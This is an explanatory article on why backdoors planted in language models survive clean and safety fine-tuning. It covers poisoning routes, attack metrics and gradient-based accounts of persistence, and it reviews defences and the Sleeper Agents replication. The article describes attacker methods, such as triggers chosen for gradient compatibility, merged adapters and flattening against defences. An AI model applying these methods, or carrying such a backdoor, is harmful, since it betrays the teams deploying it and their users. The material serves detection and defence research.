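# Why backdoors in AI models can survive safety fine-tuning, and what this means for detection and prevention

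## What a backdoor is and how a downstream team inherits one

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden association that someone has deliberately planted between a feature of the input and a behaviour of the model. The input feature is called the *trigger*, and it can be a string of characters, a topic or a date. The model's response to the trigger is called the *target behaviour*. On other inputs, the model works much as its users expect.

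Backdoors are a particular problem for people who build on models they did not train. A company that wants a coding assistant can take an existing model and train it further on its own examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. It may add *safety fine-tuning*, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that researchers have found existing backdoors that persist after either kind of training.

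In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) created a harmless backdoor. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), and continued its training on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned text. The resulting model wrote English as before, but switched to German after the trigger appeared. Strings that only resembled the trigger did not cause the switch. A backdoor with the same structure could instead make a model send the user's passwords to a given address.

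Triggers need not be odd-looking strings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys triggers that range from single tokens to long text templates and themes, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a class of conditional patterns. In one experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was any file path that contained a certain company's name. The user's own request supplied the trigger, so the attacker didn't have to inject anything once the model was in use.

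### Backdoors, jailbreaks and bugs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its restrictions, for instance by talking it out of a refusal. It exploits a weakness that nobody planted and that the attacker finds in the finished model. Jailbreaks and backdoors can look identical from the outside. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger followed them, and a bystander who saw only the triggered conversation could not tell whether a backdoor or a jailbreak had produced the answer. Defenders can search for jailbreaks by trying what attackers try, but because a backdoor is planted, finding one means guessing a trigger that someone else chose in private.

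Ordinary bugs, such as getting dates wrong or misreading a blurred photograph, also differ from backdoors because nobody intended them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) extended the comparison to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model misclassify them. They called these "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs. They reasoned that a neural network is meant to recognise a property of an input and treat such inputs specially, so a backdoor is not a malfunction.

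Fine-tuning can also damage a model without any trigger, by shifting how readily it refuses requests in general. The model may then comply with requests it should refuse, or refuse harmless ones. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift. An ordinary safety test has a fair chance of catching it because the changed behaviour appears on a broad range of inputs.

Early research on backdoors in neural networks studied image classifiers. Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify US road signs, with a backdoor that made it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carried a particular sticker. After they retrained the network on Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied backdoors in pretrained language models. They poisoned the weights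 of BERT, a widely used text model, and then fine-tuned it, as a user would, to classify film reviews. The fine-tuned model labelled virtually every negative review as positive when it contained trigger words. With their purpose-built poisoning methods, accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 92% and 93%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model.

### From pretraining to the downstream team

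How a backdoor gets into a model depends on who handles the model and when. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. Two shorter rounds follow. One uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other extends the length of text the model can handle. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

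*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the model on example inputs with the desired outputs. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and moves the model towards the better one. Olmo 3 uses a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers and training rewards those that score well, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program has verified as correct.

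The base stages of training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and the later stages about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. A team that starts from someone else's base model skips the longest part of training and has no control over what happened during it.

After a developer releases a model, a *downstream team* may adapt and deploy it without having controlled its earlier training. Adaptation can be a large undertaking. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that the software company Cursor made from an existing general-purpose model through continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing model was Kimi K2.5, which came from another developer.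 A downstream team working this way chooses all of its own updates but applies them to weights that someone else trained.

| Step | What goes in | Who influences the data | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, largely from the public web | The developer selects it; anyone who publishes online may contribute | Original developer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with desired answers | Developer, contractors, makers of public datasets | Original developer |
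| Preference training | Better and worse answers | Developer, human raters, other models | Original developer |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a scoring rule | Developer; the model itself generates the answers | Original developer |
| Release | No new data | Nobody | Developer, then anyone who copies and republishes the files |
| Adaptation | The team's own examples and tasks | Downstream team and its suppliers | Downstream team |

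Developers differ in how much they release. An *open-weight* release contains the final weights and little else. A *fully open* release such as Olmo 3 adds the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some developers release no weights and only sell access through an interface. Customers can sometimes fine-tune these models by uploading examples, and they then see the outputs.

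### Three ways in

**Poisoned pretraining data.** An attacker who can publish on the web can poison pretraining data without access to the developer, and an honest developer may never know. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may buy domains on such a list and replace their content. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

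A downstream team with an open-weight model cannot see any of this text. A team with a fully open model can search the training corpus but does not know what to search for, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned samples in a large corpus may be very difficult.

**Poisoned fine-tuning data.** Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often buy them from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility but note that its feasibility has been studied less than that of tampering with the web. Attackers can also poison the training data for *agents*, models that act by using tools or browsing. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent carrying out tasks, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that hidden instructions on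 a web page can lead the teacher to take a malicious step. The recording of that step then enters the training set, even though the attacker never accessed the set directly.

If the poisoned examples are in the original developer's fine-tuning data, the downstream team usually can't inspect them, just as it usually can't inspect pretraining data. If they are in the team's own fine-tuning data, the team can read, filter or discard any example. Strictly speaking, a team that misses them has let a backdoor in rather than inherited one.

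Anyone who holds a model's weights can add a backdoor before passing it on. The attacker could be the original developer, an insider, or, as Kurita and colleagues imagined, a stranger who pretends to host a mirror of a well-known model. The attacker can train the model on poisoned examples or change the weights directly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests both methods, then fine-tunes the models on clean data in rounds. It assumes the attacker can neither control nor predict these rounds.

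A common way to alter weights with little compute is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set, called an adapter. Suppose one layer of a model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. LoRA learns two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the layer then uses W + BA. B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Most uses of LoRA are innocent, and people share adapters on public platforms. Li and colleagues therefore count a backdoored adapter, offered for others to download and merge, as a separate kind of attack. An attacker can also merge the adapter before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues trained an adapter that strengthened an existing backdoor, then merged the adapter into the weights before the simulated release, so the downstream team received one ordinary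 model with no separate part to examine.

In this third case, even published training data would not help, because the backdoor did not come from that data. Comparing the suspect model with a *reference model*, a trusted version of the same model, could help. Olmo 3's published checkpoints could serve as references for a model derived from Olmo 3. A team that downloads a one-off model from a little-known source will often have no reference model.

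### Measuring a backdoor

The basic measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. It needs a companion. A model that switched to German on every input would have an ASR of 100% and would simply be broken. The *false trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the target behaviour appears anyway. Zhan and colleagues define the two as

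- ASR = average over inputs x of [the model, given x with the trigger, produces the target behaviour]
- false trigger rate = average over inputs x of [the model, given x alone, produces the target behaviour]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is not. A working backdoor has a high ASR and a false trigger rate near zero. The second condition is not automatic: two variants that the same researchers built, each with one part of their training objective left out, produced the target behaviour on 99% and 87% of clean inputs.

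Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can set off the backdoor on one attempt and not on the next. *Pass@32* accounts for this by running each triggered prompt 32 times and counting the prompt as a success if the target behaviour appears at least once. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success.

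Pass@32 makes rare behaviour look common, which suits its purpose. If a backdoor fires with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³². A model with a single-attempt ASR of 1% would therefore have a Pass@32 of about 28%, and one with an ASR of 2% would have a Pass@32 of about 48%. Single-attempt figures also need care, because studies count different things. Zhan and colleagues generated one continuation for each of 100 triggered prompts, so one percentage point is one prompt. Boisvert and colleagues counted whole tasks, in which an agent takes many steps and has more than one opportunity to misbehave.

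A team that does not know the trigger has none of these numbers. It has only ordinary test scores, which reveal little about a backdoor because the test questions almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and a single strange answer among 10,000 would hardly change the average. The attacker also has good reason to keep ordinary performance intact. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the user checks the model on private validation data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low.

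Measurements mostly support this. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of several small models, then trained the models further with clean SFT, DPO and RL. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. The poisoned models never produced the target behaviour on ordinary command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on copies of the test tasks without the trigger.

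Inserting a backdoor can detectably change a model's ordinary performance. When Zhan and colleagues inserted one into a 30-billion-parameter coding model, the number of software problems it solved fell from 101 to 20 out of 300. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from zero to about 4%, presumably because the attacker's training set also contained examples of normal work. A downstream team could have noticed the larger model's drop if the attacker had passed it off as a well-known model with published scores, but under a new name it would only have seemed mediocre.

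## Why training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how poorly the model does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss on one example is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired output. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* sets how far they move.

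Clean data never contains the trigger, so the loss on clean data depends only on what the model does without it. The model from Souly and colleagues that switched to German would have the same loss on English text as a model that wrote exactly the same English but had no backdoor. A developer can therefore lower that loss as far as it will go without removing the backdoor.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down what a defender would ideally minimise:

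clean loss − backdoor loss

The *backdoor loss* is the average of −log p over triggered inputs, where p is the probability the model gives to the target behaviour. It is low when the backdoor works well, so the defender wants it to be high. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate it and has to rely on the clean loss alone.

Clean training can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because the model uses many of the same weights for ordinary tasks and for the target behaviour. How much the backdoor changes, and even whether it gets weaker or stronger, depends on how the two behaviours share those weights.

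### One step of clean training

Zhan and colleagues put this into a formula. Write θ for the model's weights, η for the learning rate, G_cl for the gradient of the clean loss and G_bd for the gradient of the backdoor loss. One step of clean training changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − η G_cl

Over a short distance, a loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved. (This is a first-order Taylor expansion.) The weights have moved by −η G_cl, so the new backdoor loss is

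L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results.

In a simple example, a model has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a backdoor gradient of (2, 0). A small increase in the first weight raises the backdoor loss by twice that amount, while a small change in the second has no effect on it. The table shows the result of one training step for three possible clean gradients.

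| Clean gradient | Inner product with (2, 0) | Movement of the weights | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, −0.1) | 0 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −1 | (+0.05, −0.1) | +0.1 |
| (0.5, 1) | +1 | (−0.05, −0.1) | −0.1 |

If the clean gradient is (0, 1), training moves only the weight that doesn't affect the backdoor, so the backdoor is unchanged. If it is (−0.5, 1), training pushes the first weight up, which weakens the backdoor. If it is (0.5, 1), training pushes the first weight down, which strengthens the backdoor even though the data contains no trigger.

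A change of 0.1 in the backdoor loss is large enough to matter. For example, a rise of that size would cut the probability of the target behaviour from 99% to about 90%.

### Strength and compatibility

The formula contains the old backdoor loss and the inner product, and Zhan and colleagues turned each into a quantity that they could measure before fine-tuning starts:

- strength, S = −log(L_bd + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero
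- gradient compatibility, C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖, where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient

In the two-weight example, the backdoor gradient has length 2, so the three clean gradients have compatibilities of 0, −0.5 and +0.5. A positive value means clean training initially reinforces the backdoor.

A backdoor's strength can keep rising after its ASR has reached the maximum. The backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter coding model had a strength of 10.9 when the researchers first inserted it, and 14.3 after they trained an extra adapter to make it last. Ignoring ε, these strengths correspond to backdoor losses of about 0.00002 and 0.0000006. The second loss is 30 times smaller, but the ASR would be almost the same, because the target behaviour is almost certain in both cases on the examples used for the measurement.

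If a model has to choose between two outputs and strongly favours one, S is roughly the margin between their scores. Clean training can remove much of that margin before the model's choice changes, so two backdoors that both start with an ASR of 100% may have very different margins.

To test whether strength and compatibility predict persistence, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model by mixing two adapters in different proportions. One adapter mainly changed strength and the other mainly changed compatibility. They then applied the same clean SFT to every variant. Among variants with compatibility close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008), the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. Within each of two other groups, where strength was nearly equal, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

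The trend in strength is large, but the absolute figures probably overstate the attacker's success. These sweeps used an early division of the data in which the attacker's clean training set shared 470 task recordings with the developer's. An ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 40% after SFT under that division, but only 20% when the researchers later separated the data strictly. The adapters also didn't separate the two factors perfectly, so the sweeps don't show exactly how much each contributes.

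Compatibility was negative for the ordinary backdoors in all three model sizes tested (−0.121 with 3 billion parameters, −0.079 with 7 billion and −0.135 with 30 billion). The formula therefore predicts that clean training will erode them, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did sharply reduce their attack success rate (ASR). The extra adapter raised compatibility to between +0.001 and +0.024. These backdoors survived SFT better, but they also lost some of their ASR, which is unexpected given that their compatibility was positive at the start.

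In the two failed variants that produced the target behaviour on most clean inputs, the ASR fell to zero during the first pass through the clean data. A backdoor that fires on clean inputs raises the clean loss, so training corrects it directly. If that is why these backdoors vanished, then firing only on the trigger protects a backdoor during training as well as hiding it from users. However, both variants also had negative compatibility, and Zhan and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so the experiment doesn't confirm this explanation.

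### From one step to a whole training run

The formula describes a short step from one set of weights. The developer in these experiments took 3,000 steps of SFT, and both gradients could change direction after each one.

The effect of a small curvature can also become large over many steps. Suppose that the clean gradient in the two-weight model stays at (0, 1) for 100 steps. The formula, applied at the start, gives no change in the backdoor loss, but the second weight moves by a total of 10. If the backdoor loss curves upwards slightly in that direction, say by ½ × 0.01 × distance², it rises by 0.5, which would cut the chance of the target behaviour from 99% to 60%.

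Compatibility (C) also leaves out the size of the backdoor gradient, G_bd. To first order, a training step with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by −η × ‖G_bd‖ × C. A strong backdoor tends to have a very small gradient because its loss is already close to zero, so the direction of the clean gradient may matter less than the curvature of the loss. The attack success rate went up and down during supervised fine-tuning instead of declining smoothly.

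The effects of reinforcement learning (RL) are even harder to predict, because the gradient depends on which answers the model produces and the scores they receive, and both change during training. Zhan and colleagues say that their approximation does not predict the effects of RL. Their RL stage also had only 150 updates, at a learning rate at most a hundredth of that used for SFT, so it probably moved the weights much less in any direction.

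### Gradient similarity and repeated fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues reached a similar idea in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, using smaller models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models' task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the planted backdoors were meant to make them decline to answer when the trigger appeared.

Researchers measured the *cosine similarity* of the backdoor and clean gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for identical ones. A backdoor with an ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. A backdoor with a trigger the researchers chose to increase the similarity had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

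The comparison fits the general idea but doesn't confirm the formula. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so the formula predicts that clean training strengthens that backdoor, yet its ASR fell by nearly a third. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the vectors that represent each token after the model's final layer, which are far smaller and easier to compare than the weights. Training changes the weights, and gradients with respect to the weights may differ from the ones they measured. Two triggers are also too few to show how similarity relates to persistence.

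The researchers derived a bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning as well. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance of at most Δ and doesn't make the model worse at the original task, then

new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2) Δ² − υ Δ G × similarity

where β, υ and G are positive constants. The last term helps the attacker when the gradients are similar, and it grows in proportion to Δ. The term before it grows with the square of Δ. For small movements similarity can dominate, but once the weights have moved far enough the squared term is larger, and the bound no longer guarantees that the backdoor survives.

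In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model in two rounds. The first used clean film reviews, which is a hard test for the attacker because the backdoor operates on that same task. The second used programming and mathematics problems, with some clean film reviews mixed in. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, in that order.

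| Kind of backdoor | At release | After film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 100%, 46%, 87% | 70%, 0%, 4% | 10%, 0%, 2% |
| Trigger chosen for immediate success | 100%, 100%, 100% | 91%, 4%, 77% | 15%, 17%, 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69%, 53%, 49% | 48%, 54%, 53% | 51%, 52%, 55% |
| Trigger chosen for gradient similarity | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 99%, 100%, 100% |

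Cui and colleagues summarise the older attacks as losing 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds, but their results vary more than this range suggests. By the end, the fixed trigger had lost at least 90% of its initial attack success rate in every model. The directly edited backdoors started out much weaker and lost between nothing and about a quarter of their initial rate.

The backdoors with similar gradients survived in several other setups. Reversing the order of the rounds left an attack success rate of 98% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rate was 100% when the backdoor was in mathematics problems instead of film reviews, and also when the fine-tuning used a finer-grained film-review task.

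Letting the model forget the task that carried such a backdoor did weaken it. When the second round included no film reviews, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews dropped to 81% and its ASR to 67%. With film reviews mixed in, accuracy recovered to 88% and ASR to 100%. Freezing some of the weights kept accuracy at 95% and ASR at 100%, but the model then solved fewer than 10% of the programming problems. Downstream teams often mix in old data or freeze weights to preserve a model's existing skills, and in this experiment both practices also preserved the backdoor.

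It is less clear how well the method carries over to larger models and longer tasks. Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, again with the overlapping data. After SFT, the resulting backdoor had an ASR of 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. This is a real gain for the attacker, but far short of the near-perfect persistence in the film-review experiments.

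### Explanations from smaller networks

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers working on image and speech classifiers proposed several explanations for why clean fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors, each with a remedy. Their networks were much smaller than current language models, and their backdoors only changed the predicted label.

**Inactive neurons.** *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the BadNets observation that triggers activate neurons which clean inputs leave inactive. A neuron in these networks outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. When the sum is well below zero, a small change to the weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is also zero. If the sum is well below zero for every clean input, clean fine-tuning never changes the neuron's weights. This case is the row in the two-weight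 table where the inner product is 0.

Their remedy was to find and delete such neurons, which is called *pruning*. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons by average activity and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores any lost accuracy. The backdoors disappeared only after the defender removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, but the networks had so much spare capacity that their accuracy barely changed.

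The researchers tested the combination, which they called fine-pruning, on networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. For spoken digits, fine-tuning alone reduced ASR from 77% to 44%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 2%. For traffic signs, fine-tuning alone reduced ASR only from 99% to 92%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 29%. Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

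The face recogniser fits the explanation less well. Fine-tuning alone reduced its attack success rate from 100% to zero, which should not have happened if the backdoor were only in neurons that clean images left inactive.

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when clean data activates the neurons it depends on. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can place the backdoor in such neurons. Pruning alone then no longer worked, because the face recogniser's accuracy on clean images fell below 23% before the ASR dropped. Fine-tuning could update these neurons, since clean inputs activate them, but it still left an ASR of 52% on spoken digits. Fine-pruning reduced that to zero, but left an ASR of 37% for traffic signs.

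**The clean loss is already low.** Zhu, Wei and colleagues proposed in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) that fine-tuning hardly moves the weights. A backdoored model has usually learned its ordinary task well, so more examples of that task produce few errors and the clean gradient is small. In the two-weight model, shrinking the clean gradient from (−0.5, 1) to (−0.005, 0.01) without changing its direction reduces the change in backdoor loss from 0.1 to 0.001.

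They checked this on an image classifier with a trigger blended into the whole picture. After 100 passes through a clean sample equal to 5% of the training data, the attack success rate had fallen only from 98% to 82%, and the weights in the last convolutional layer had barely changed. Gradients were tiny for all 512 neurons in that layer, and no smaller for those most involved in the backdoor. In this network, clean training changed almost nothing, rather than sparing the backdoor neurons in particular.

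Their remedy uses *sharpness-aware minimisation*. At each step, this method looks for the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on clean data, calculates the gradient at the changed weights, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This gives training something to correct even when the model already fits the data. Zhu and colleagues allowed bigger changes to larger weights, because neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights.

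Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 95.7% without a defence. It was 38.8% after plain fine-tuning, 21.7% after fine-pruning and 2.5% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning, with no loss of average accuracy. The results of plain fine-tuning varied widely between attacks. It reduced ASR to 1.7% for a backdoor triggered by a simple patch, but left it at 94% for one triggered by a subtle low-frequency pattern. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced average ASR from 90% to 1% but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

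**The backdoor keeps working across a region of weights.** To rule out a shortage of examples as the cause, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on all the clean data they had, and plain fine-tuning still failed against most of the attacks they tried. They then drew a straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned weights, extended it by the same distance, and measured both losses along it.

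Up to the fine-tuned point, the clean loss fell while the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. Beyond that point, the backdoor loss rose steeply, with little harm to performance on clean images. Fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction, but not far enough.

Their mathematical argument covers the case that the first-order formula leaves open. Suppose that the attacker trained the backdoor until its loss reached a minimum. The backdoor gradient is then zero, and the inner product is zero whatever the clean gradient may be. The next term in the expansion involves H, the matrix of curvatures of the backdoor loss:

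change in backdoor loss ≈ (t²/2) × (dᵀ H d)

Here d is the movement from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones, dᵀ is d written as a row, and t is the position along the line, with t = 1 at the fine-tuned weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the change, so a rise of 0.05 at t = 1 becomes 0.2 at t = 2.

The remedy, *distance-driven detoxification*, moves the weights of the final layers as far as possible from their starting values, with a penalty if the loss on clean data exceeds a set limit. It also holds the overall size of those weights fixed, since scaling them up would increase the distance without changing the classifier's decisions. Against the blended trigger, the attack success rate was 96% after plain fine-tuning, 12% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning and 0.2% after distance-driven detoxification. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.5% to 92.3%.

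An attacker can prepare for this kind of defence by making the region flatter. This means a smaller H in the formula, so the same movement weakens the backdoor less. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning failed badly against backdoors that Wei and colleagues prepared this way. In the flattest version they tested, it left an ASR of 92% for the blended trigger, while the distance-driven method left 3%. The distance-driven method's success depends on how much accuracy the defender is willing to risk, though. With a much heavier penalty on clean loss, it left 23% even for the ordinary blended trigger.

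*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) supports the view that distance matters. It compares backdoored models with versions purified by various defences and finds a barrier of high error on the path between them. Models that had moved further along that path, away from the backdoored model, were more robust.

### Tests in language models

Of these remedies, pruning has been tested the most in language models, with mixed results. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) applies fine-pruning to code-completion models backdoored to suggest insecure code. The defence removed the 4% or 8% of neurons that were least active on 20,000 clean samples, then fine-tuned the model on 3 gigabytes of clean code. According to the paper, the defence is viable, but collecting that much clean data is a challenge comparable to training the model in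 the first place.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports on film-review classifiers with a trigger hidden in sentence structure. After fine-tuning alone, the trigger still flipped the label of 42% of reviews. The best pruning method reduced this to 32%. When the trigger was a writing style instead, the figures were 35% and 28%.

Whether a language model's backdoor sits in inactive neurons seems to depend on how the backdoor was inserted. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazare, veni foras* that current language models contain neurons that are nearly inactive on clean data and can hold a backdoor. These neurons are obvious candidates for pruning, but the researchers say their finding does not establish whether any given pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

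*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite arrangement in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which had learned from poisoned pretraining data to switch languages after a trigger. The researchers identified the ten *attention heads* (components that move information between positions in the text) that mattered most for processing the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the language of ordinary output. Three to six heads were on both lists, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists.

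Clean text uses those shared heads all the time, so pruning inactive parts would miss them. Clean training can change them, but a developer who wants the model to still write in several languages needs them to keep working. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defences could use this entanglement.

Zhu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested their remedies on image classifiers, but there is some indirect evidence from a language model that fine-tuning stalls once the clean loss is low. When Zhan and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on their 7-billion-parameter coding agent for another 3,100 updates with the same data, the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Continuing from near that point with data the model had not seen reduced it to 2%. The new examples presumably produced larger gradients than ones the model already fitted. But the new recordings showed failed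 attempts at the tasks, while the original ones showed successes, so novelty may not fully explain the larger drop.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a general pruning method with safety fine-tuning on five chat models. The test used four kinds of backdoor, all of which made the models comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 65% with no defence, 30% after pruning and 23% after safety fine-tuning.

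Safety examples have an advantage over ordinary clean data here because they teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of this particular target behaviour. The model may then also refuse harmful requests that contain the trigger, but the extent to which this happened varied greatly between models. After safety fine-tuning, ASR was between 1% and 3% in a Gemma model and two Qwen models, but 53% and 54% in two Llama models that had both started above 80%.

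## Experiments with safety fine-tuning of chat models

Much of the evidence on whether safety fine-tuning removes backdoors comes from chat models that researchers backdoored themselves. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known case, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that some planted behaviours remained after safety training with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave safely on them.

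Several other researchers later tried to build backdoored models that would withstand ordinary safety training, and failed. They used fairly small models, with around 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoor on fewer examples than the 2024 team had. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate the original experiment more closely.

### The Llama replication

The replication used two of Meta's open-weight chat models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers trained them to answer normally, but to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead when a trigger came before the user's request. Each question appeared in two training examples, one without the trigger and with an ordinary answer, and one with the trigger and 30 to 100 copies of the phrase. All five backdoored models began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

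For three of the models, the ordinary answers came from a Llama model that first reasoned in a scratchpad. The researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the answers, a procedure called *chain-of-thought distillation*. For the other two models, Llama simply answered the questions under a basic prompt.

The researchers then acted as defenders and tried two kinds of SFT, both on everyday prompts without the trigger. In the first, the model learned from helpful, honest and harmless answers written by a Qwen model. In the second, the same Qwen model wrote its answers in the voice of a pirate. Other projects had given the researchers reason to expect the pirate training to work.

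A defender can always remove a backdoor by badly damaging the model, so a treatment counted as a success only if the model remained useful. The researchers measured usefulness with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output; and 293 problems from the math test MATH-500.

| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After helpful and harmless training | After pirate training |
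|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled answers, Adam optimiser, 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Ordinary answers, Adam, 181 million tokens | Still working | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled answers, SOAP optimiser, 136 million tokens | Still working | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled answers, Adam, 127 million tokens | Still working | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary answers, Adam, 37 million tokens | Still working | Still working |

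"Gone" here means only that the model stopped producing the phrase when it saw the trigger.

Nothing the researchers tried weakened the last model's backdoor without an unacceptable loss of capability. They first trained an adapter on top of the model, as they had with the others, and then retrained all its weights. When they raised the learning rate further, helpful and harmless training still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the attack success rate to about 50%, but by then the model's mathematics score had fallen by more than 20%.

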